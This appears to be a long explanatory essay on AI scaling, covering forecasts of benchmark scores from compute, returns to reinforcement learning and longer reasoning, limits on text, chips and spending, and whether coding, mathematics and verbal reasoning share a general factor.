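The evidence for the fourth step was GPT-3's clear improvement over GPT-2, which nost thought was much weaker evidence than it looked. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on many tasks as a fine-tuned BERT, a model some 500 times smaller. Either prompting failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little. Larger models are also better at guessing what task a prompt calls for, so a higher score can reflect a better understanding of the request rather than a new skill.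 On this view, scaling mainly made existing abilities more reliable. Models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but their reasoning would stay weak compared with their other abilities, and the improvement would lead to little.

By November 2021 nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed the draft. A method for tuning prompts automatically had brought GPT models level with BERT models of similar size, so GPT's earlier disadvantage looked more like a problem with prompting. Early results from BIG-bench also included two tasks on which performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters. The forecast about reasoning has since held up poorly, at least in mathematics. The logical point still holds, though, because the scaling formulas contain no term for usefulness, and the link between loss and ability therefore has to be measured.

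### Predicting scores from compute

In an early attempt to predict a large model's performance from smaller training runs, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the model's success rate on a subset of short programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. Both predictions were close, but OpenAI chose the problems it could predict, and it said in its 2023 technical report that some abilities remained hard to forecast.

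More systematic work has confirmed that accuracy on some tasks improves steadily as the loss falls, while on others it levels off, and on a few it gets worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from the first 20% of a training run. The network learned from 144 earlier runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave that method the true future loss.

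One version of the network received the model's probability for each of 256,000 tokens, another received only the average, and a third received no information about loss. The first version did best. On eight of the ten main groups of tasks, the version with only the average did worse than the version with no loss information. The average evidently leaves out much of the information about ability in the individual token probabilities. On unfamiliar families of models, the S-shaped curves had about four times their usual error, so a curve fitted to one developer's models may not fit another's. Hu and colleagues tested no model larger than 12 billion parameters, though, and forecasting the rest of a training run is easier than forecasting a model whose training hasn't started.

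In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask what score, rather than what loss, a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the post-training methods available at the time. They use data from about 5,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download, and from more than 2,000 others they tested themselves. The newest models are from March 2026.

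Models built with the same amount of compute can get very different scores, because developers fine-tune them in different ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the score that 98% of models built with a given amount of compute fall below, rather than using the best model, which may be an outlier. One fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best version scored 36%. The top-scoring version may well have been trained on the test questions.

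The estimated limit is an S-shaped curve:

score = s + h / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

Here C is the pretraining compute, s is the lowest level, h is the height of the rise, and a and b set the rise's position and steepness. To push the curve up to the limit, Zhang and colleagues make the penalty 49 times as large for a model above the curve as for one the same distance below it. Fitting an ordinary average would put the curve in the middle of the models.

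To test whether the limits last, they then divided the leaderboard's models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked each curve against the models from the next period. If a limit is stable, about 2% of the newer models should exceed it. The table also gives the estimated limit at 10²⁴ operations, less than twice Chinchilla's compute.

| Test | What it measures | Limit at 10²⁴ operations | Did the limit hold? |
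|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% | Yes |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-bench | 70% | Yes |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about short stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Mostly, but it moved early on |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in a mathematics collection | 54% | No, it kept rising |

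For the four stable tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. The curves also held for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves, though the main exceptions were again in mathematics. This is some of the best evidence that compute sets a fairly dependable limit on certain abilities.

The 2-point figure is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. A flat line, which ignores compute, missed its target share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Because only about 2% of models should lie above the line, a line can pass this check and still be too high for small models and too low for large ones. On a stricter measure, which also counts how far each model lies from the line, the curve's error was about a fifth lower than the flat line's. Compute clearly helps predict the limit, but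 it leaves a lot unexplained.

Post-training adds more on tests of mathematics and instruction-following than on the other tests. Models that have only been through pretraining already score close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and MATH Level 5, so better post-training has much more room to raise scores on those two. A developer can teach a model to check its working or keep to a word limit without giving it much new knowledge, but the model can't reason its way to a fact about enzymes that it never learned.

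Zhang and colleagues find the same contrast when they hold model size fixed. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. The MMLU-Pro limit rose for models of this size, while staying stable for a given amount of compute, because later models of the same size have usually trained on far more text and so used more compute. This probably explains part of the gain in mathematics too. But on MATH Level 5, newer models also beat older ones that used the same compute, mostly among models that used a lot of it.

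These results partly answer nostalgebraist. On knowledge and science questions, feasible increases in compute do raise scores, at a rate that held from one generation of models to the next. Mathematics scores have improved the most, but much of that improvement came from something other than more pretraining. A believer in scaling could fairly reply that better post-training needs a capable model to work on. The gains were concentrated among models with the most compute, which supports that reply.

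Test questions that leak into training data could also raise mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in the 2025 AIME, an American competition. They checked whether models released after the problems became public did better on them than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. These models did do better, but the difference could easily have been chance, so leakage may explain a little of the improvement but probably not most of it.

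The curves describe what developers have achieved so far, so a new method could raise any of them. They are also based mainly on models with public weights, which are usually less capable than the leading closed ones. Zhang and colleagues also examined data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which covers many closed models. They found that scores on graduate-level science questions still rose clearly with pretraining compute, but scores on the two mathematics tests did not. Pretraining compute excludes the compute used for reinforcement learning and for letting a model reason longer before it answers, both of which probably matter a great deal in mathematics.

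## Can the growth in compute and data continue?

Using ten times as much compute for pretraining lowers the loss by a few percent. Developers still scale pretraining, but since late 2024 they have also put far more compute into reinforcement learning and into running models for longer on each answer. These three uses of compute have different returns and limits.

### Compute spent on answering

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, however hard the question is. If it has to answer immediately, it can do very little computation to find the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To multiply 23 by 18, it can write that 20 × 18 is 360, that 3 × 18 is 54, and that the total is 414. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so it can build on results it could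 not have reached in one go.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that PaLM solved 18% of a set of school-level word problems when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 57% when they included the reasoning. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 learn to write long chains of thought without being shown any. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a similar model without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to score as well on some science and mathematics tests.

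Longer reasoning takes more compute for every answer. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 2.8 × 10¹³ operations to write 200 tokens (2N per token, where N is the number of parameters) and a hundred times as many to write 20,000. A developer pays for pretraining once, however many people use the model, but longer reasoning makes each use more expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that most of the recent gains from reasoning models come from these longer chains of thought. If he is right, developers would have to keep paying for those gains each time the model is used.

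That conclusion may be too strong. Developers can keep a model's correct solutions and train the next model on them, so that it reaches the same answers in fewer tokens. Comparisons between public models also don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because a new release often has a different base model and post-training as well.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Ord points out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards supplies very little information. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, but a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets feedback on whether its answer was right, and that feedback is at most one bit. However, that bit concerns something developers care about, whereas many of pretraining's corrections concern minor details such as commas.

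The most systematic public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor chip) to compare training recipes, and scored the models on mathematics problems held back from training. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

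R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and gets halfway after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. Doubling the compute from 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours adds about 7 points, while doubling it from 80,000 to 160,000 adds about 2.

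For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning closely predicted the next 50,000. Reinforcement learning can therefore be as predictable as pretraining, at least on problems like those used in training. Most changes to the training recipe affected only how fast the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling.

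*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) gives a much less encouraging estimate of the return on reinforcement learning, based on charts that OpenAI published for o1. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute per answer raised its score on the AIME, the American mathematics competition, from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first would take about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Ord extends the comparison to pretraining and concludes that a gain like the one between two GPT generations would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

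While reinforcement learning was a small part of training, large increases in it added little to the total compute. xAI reported that Grok 4, in 2025, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the compute for the whole training run by 5.5. But Ord's slope comes from one early reasoning model on one test, and Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that a better training recipe can change the performance reached with the same compute. Nobody outside the companies knows the slope for the leading models of late 2026.

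### The supply of text

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with an uncertainty range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trend at the time continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A developer who started there and used two and a half times as much text each year would reach 300 trillion in a little over three years.

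The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) proposed a formula for what the repeats are worth, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out as follows:

effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how quickly the repeats lose their value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that R* is about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the unique data, which is nearly as good as fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times the unique data, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

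Under this formula, repeating never does harm. In practice it can, because a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, a problem called overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with up to a billion parameters, on up to 6 billion unique tokens. They kept the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a penalty. In its simplest version the penalty is

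P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, and doubling the unique data halves it. A more detailed version fitted better still, with each extra pass doing more damage than the one before.

They then tested the advice that follows from each formula by training the model it recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the results were:

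| Formula | Parameters | Passes over the data | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

When text is short, a developer can thus do better by putting extra compute into a larger model than by repeating the text more often. This too has a limit. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fit a formula in which overfitting depends on the model's size and the amount of unique data:

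L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, D is the number of unique tokens, and T is the total number of tokens processed, including repeats. The three terms of h account for a model being too small, training too little, and being too large for its data. For any fixed D, increasing model size beyond a certain point makes performance worse, even with unlimited compute. Bryant and Liu's formula predicted held-out runs better than competing formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons. But its constants depend on the training recipe, so a recipe that prevents memorisation could change the size at which larger models start to do worse.

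Weight decay is the best-tested way to do that. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep supporting it. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual strength reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retuned weight decay along with the other training settings, which lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million unique tokens from 3.88 to 3.42 (a drop in perplexity from 48 to 31).

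Xu and colleagues also hid random words in the input while the model still had to predict what came next, which makes it harder for the model to recognise a passage it has memorised. When added to strong weight decay, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, though each training step needed a second pass through the network.

Synthetic data, meaning text that models write for training, can help more than repeating existing text. The Chinese company Moonshot AI's technical report on *Kimi K2* (2025) compared training on ten passes over a set of texts with training on one pass over ten rewordings of them. The model trained on the originals answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, and the one trained on the rewordings answered 28.9%. But rewording adds no new facts. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models degrade over several generations if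 each one trains on the previous one's output, though later work found that keeping the human text in the training data largely prevents this. Synthetic data seems most likely to add something new in mathematics and code, where a program can discard wrong answers.

If compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and a developer follows Chinchilla's rule of scaling data and parameters equally, the amount of text needed grows by a factor of √4.5, or about 2.1, each year. Four passes over the data would then cover nearly two years of growth, and the hidden words about four months. These are guesses at best, because frontier models train on trillions of tokens, whereas the experiments behind the four-pass figure used fewer than 200 billion unique tokens and those on hidden words at most 400 million. But they suggest that for some years the shortage of text will make progress more expensive without stopping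 it.

### Chips, power and money

According to Stanford (2026), OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for about 100 days, and one estimate puts the electricity used at 50 million kilowatt-hours. That is an average of 21 megawatts. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the total power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about 1,400 times as much, though most of that capacity serves other models and their users.

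Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 and 2025 show how quickly the largest training runs had been growing:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 4 to 5 times |
| Power drawn by the largest runs | About 2 times |
| Cost of the most expensive runs | 2 to 3 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times |

Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Gains in efficiency multiply with growth in compute, so tripling efficiency while using 4.5 times the compute has the effect of about 13 times the compute. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity and chip production to become obstacles before data did.

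The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish parameter counts, training tokens or how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that additional compute improved models more in post-training. A more capable model therefore hasn't necessarily used more training compute.

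Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, 77% more than the year before, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Growth at that rate can't last long, since two more years of it would take their annual spending past $2 trillion. To spend that much, the companies would need much higher revenue from AI, or investors willing to wait for it.

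### What people mean when they say scaling is ending

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out in November 2026. According to the summary in *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks scaling drove the main advances since 2021, but new, high-quality data is now scarce and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. It also thinks that AI "is not yet paying its way".

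Sara Hooker, one of the panel's twelve members, makes a related case in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, so the essay and the report are not independent judgements. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), an article written by an AI model, repeats her example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outscored Falcon 180B, a leading open model from the year before, with about 1/22 of the parameters.

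The example is good evidence against judging a model by its parameter count. It is weaker evidence against scaling data, because Meta trained the small model on about four times as much text as was used for Falcon (15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion). By the 6ND rule, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, so better methods and data greatly reduced the compute needed. But more compute still helped. Meta also trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which scored 79.5% on MMLU, compared with 66.6% for the small one.

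Measurements of what models can do, by contrast, show rapid improvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

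It is less certain that progress is accelerating than that it is happening. METR noted that its estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the result but concedes that public models alone could also be read as showing one jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before.

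These findings conflict with the AI100 report much less than the headlines do. The panel uses "scaling" to mean training with more compute and data, while Hooker's example concerns the number of parameters. METR measured capability, which can keep rising when growth in compute, data or parameters slows, and its explanation for the speed-up fits the panel's expectation of smarter methods quite well. The panel doesn't predict a standstill either. In its takeaways, listed in Smith (2026), *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the panel describes a shift towards reasoning and using compute while answering, which would count as more scaling if the term covered all compute. It also warns that the next five years could be as surprising as the last five if the pace holds.

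How far better methods can replace compute is still disputed. If they mostly replace it, progress can continue on a smaller budget, and developers with little money can catch up. If they mostly make extra compute more productive, the companies with the most chips will stay ahead, and a shortage of power or money would slow the whole field. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some evidence. METR saw no major obstacle from algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind several times during the review. The report also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

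## Do coding, mathematics and verbal reasoning improve together?

In late 2026 the leading models do well at coding, mathematics and verbal reasoning. On FrontierSWE v2, which tests how well a model programs on its own, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, compared with 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 56.3%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and file storage.

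GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress on that test. A team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They took 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude. The agents only had to translate a proof that mathematicians have had since the 1990s, but that takes both mathematics and programming.

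Verbal reasoning is harder to define. One possible test is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions by specialists in many fields, although a large part of it is mathematics. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, measured 53% for Claude Fable 5 in June, and several newer models have come out since. Legal work is closer to what most people mean by verbal reasoning. On Harvey LAB-AA, a model has to find the relevant facts in several documents and use them to produce work that meets every requirement. A serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score for that assignment to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, passes more than twice as often as Fable 5.2.

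Scores on different tests can't be compared directly, because the people who write each test decide how hard it is. A model that scores 97.6% in mathematics and 69.9% in coding isn't necessarily better at mathematics. Changes in scores are more informative. The Next Web (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own figures. Scores rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on a test of scientific workflows. All three scores improved in one release, but we can't tell from one release whether the gains had the same cause.

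### Correlation and the general factor

Researchers look for a common cause by comparing many models on many tests. Suppose that six models have these invented scores:

| Model | Year | Coding | Mathematics | Verbal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 2025 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 2025 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| E | 2026 | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| F | 2026 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

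The correlation between two tests measures how closely their scores rise and fall together. With x and y as a model's scores on the two tests, and x̄ and ȳ as the averages, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation between coding and mathematics is 1,550/1,750, or 0.89. Verbal reasoning happens to have the same correlation with each of them.

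Principal component analysis summarises all the tests at once. It first rescales them so that each has the same spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most, which is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. In this table every test gets the same weight, so the first component is simply a model's average after rescaling. When K tests all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the first component's share of the total variation, or variance, is

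(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With three tests and a correlation of 0.89 between them, a single component explains about 92% of the variance in scores. A model's position on this component is enough to make a good guess at all three of its scores.

A single dimension that accounts for this much is called a general factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904, after finding that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human test results. Some researchers instead use factor analysis, a related method that analyses only the variance that tests share, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those from principal components.

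### What researchers find in real scores

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), an early large study, compared 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and larger models tended to score higher on the factor. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because the tests seemed to depend more on accumulated knowledge than on the ability to handle new problems.

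Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how each pair ranked the models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test would. Epoch AI's notes on method reverse the two figures, probably by mistake, but the gap is small either way. Some pairs of tests had only five models in common.

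The most recent of these studies, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used Artificial Analysis's results as of 6 July 2026. Zhu counted each model at each reasoning setting as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve tests. The tests covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, following instructions and finding information in long documents, and four of them imitated paid professional work or multi-step tasks. The average correlation between tests was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance.

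Researchers disagree about how many further factors there are, partly because they use different rules for counting them. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks. Zhu mentions another study, of 60 models, that found eight. Zhu counts a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size, and finds one. The first factor had the weight of 9.53 tests, far above the 1.79 that random data could produce, but the second had the weight of only 0.91 tests, below its threshold of 1.57.

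A factor too small to pass this rule can still help predict scores. Zhu left out each of the four tests of professional work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. A simple average of those tests explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement depended on the prediction method. The average did better than the factors when the method was based on decision trees, though such methods fitted worse. One number seems to capture most, but not all, of the differences between these models.

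### Later models are better at everything

Correlations like these can be high even when skill in one domain doesn't improve skill in another. In the invented table, they are high only because the 2026 models beat the 2024 models in all three domains. Subtracting each year's average from the scores of that year's two models changes all three correlations from 0.89 to −0.33. The first component's share drops from 92% to 44%, and a second component is just as large. In two of the three years, the model that was better at coding was worse at mathematics.

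Real data are less extreme. Zhu estimated how each test's scores rose with release date, subtracted that trend and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu used one entry per model instead of one per reasoning setting, the fall was 24.1 points. Later models have better data and training, so subtracting the trend also removes some real progress and may be too severe an adjustment for measuring how capable models have become.

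Krakauer made a similar correction for 19 models on five tests, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between tests stayed positive, averaging 0.71, so most of his general factor remained. But he subtracted a linear trend, and progress on some tests was clearly not linear, so the correction may not have removed all of the effect of time.

Corrected scores on school-level word problems correlated most strongly with those on short programming exercises (0.90), and scores on competition mathematics with those on graduate-level science (0.86). The weakest correlation, 0.47, was between the word problems and the science questions. These results are tentative because they cover only 19 models, but they suggest that "coding" and "mathematics" may not be the right categories. Working accurately through a routine procedure may be one skill, whatever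 the subject, and solving a hard problem another.

Release dates are only one reason for caution. Most models learn from overlapping web text, so scores on two tests can correlate because the same text helps with both. Developers also know which tests their customers and rivals look at, and a company that buys practice problems for a coding test and a mathematics test will raise both scores, even if neither set of problems helps with the other subject. Psychologists who study human test scores rarely have to account for subjects being designed to do well on the tests.

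### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and has since weakened. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using tests of general knowledge, school-level word problems, competition mathematics and short programs:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
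| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with OpenAI's first reasoning models. His explanation is that developers had previously improved all skills at once by making models larger, while training for reasoning raised some abilities much more than others. This is plausible and fits the evidence that post-training helps mathematics more than it helps knowledge.

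But Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish it. With four models and four tests, the first component has to explain at least a third of the variance, and by a rough calculation it would explain around 60% on average even if the scores were random and unrelated, which is close to the observed 64%. The average correlation of 0.43 weakly suggests a positive relationship, but with so few models the true correlation could easily be much higher or lower. Some of the tests had also become too easy by then. When every model scores above 90%, the small differences between them are largely due to luck, which doesn't correlate across tests.

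When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time and analysed all of them together, the first component never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. This method may hide the decline, because old, weak models stay in the data and keep the correlations high, while the period-by-period analysis may exaggerate it. Whether reasoning models split the general factor is therefore still open.

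### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures most of the variation, a single number can usefully track progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at its core:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the scores it has collected.

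Suppose a coding test has a difficulty of 140, a mathematics test has a difficulty of 150, and α is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 150 should then score 73% in coding and 50% in mathematics. If one model took only the coding test and scored 73%, and another took only the mathematics test and scored 50%, the index gives both a capability of 150. This lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same test, including old models whose tests are now too easy for newer ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

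Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the software tasks that models could complete. If that still holds, the length is doubling about every four months.

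We can't use the index to determine whether coding, mathematics and verbal reasoning share a cause, because it is built on the assumption that ability has a single dimension. It would rise just as steadily if developers were improving each skill separately. A model that is outstanding in one narrow field may get a low score, and one trained for popular tests may get too high a score.

Epoch AI also recalculates the index using only tests of mathematics or only tests of software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering and lower in mathematics than their general scores predicted. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, however, the mathematics score was within one point of the general score. These subject scores can show a model's relative strengths but not whether coding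 is improving faster than mathematics overall, because Epoch AI rescales them to rise at the same pace as the general index.

Claude then improved sharply at mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 as recently as early 2026, and Fable 5 reached 88%. Evidently, one skill can lag behind another for several model generations and then catch up within months.

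### The same pace from different starting points

METR measures models in human working time instead of test scores. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a human professional two hours. Using software and research tasks, METR found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other kinds of work. In early results, models had roughly similar time horizons on software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizon was about 100 times shorter when they operated a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar exponential growth across domains, but METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by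 several orders of magnitude.

Correlations do not measure this difference, so skills can improve together even when a model is expert at one job and useless at another. Suppose the horizons for software and computer use both double every six months, but the computer-use horizon is 100 times shorter. Their logarithms would be perfectly correlated because both rise at the same rate. Yet computer use would need between six and seven doublings to reach software's current level, which would take more than three years.

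A time horizon also depends on the tasks that researchers choose. METR's main collection consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR compares the models to someone with little background knowledge of a project, such as a new employee, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a full day of an experienced employee's work.

### One ability, or many that developers pay for?

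Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written for Epoch AI after Google released Gemini 3, distinguishes two possible explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, coding, mathematics and other skills each take separate work to improve, and developers pay for all of that work because customers want models with all of these skills.

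Both worlds can produce the same scores. For example, three generations of a model might score 20, 40 and 60 in both coding and mathematics. In the deep world this happens because one underlying ability has doubled and then reached three times its original level, while in the contingent world it happens because the developer has spent equal amounts on coding problems and mathematics problems. In both cases the correlation is 1, and a principal component analysis would find a single component that explains all the variance.

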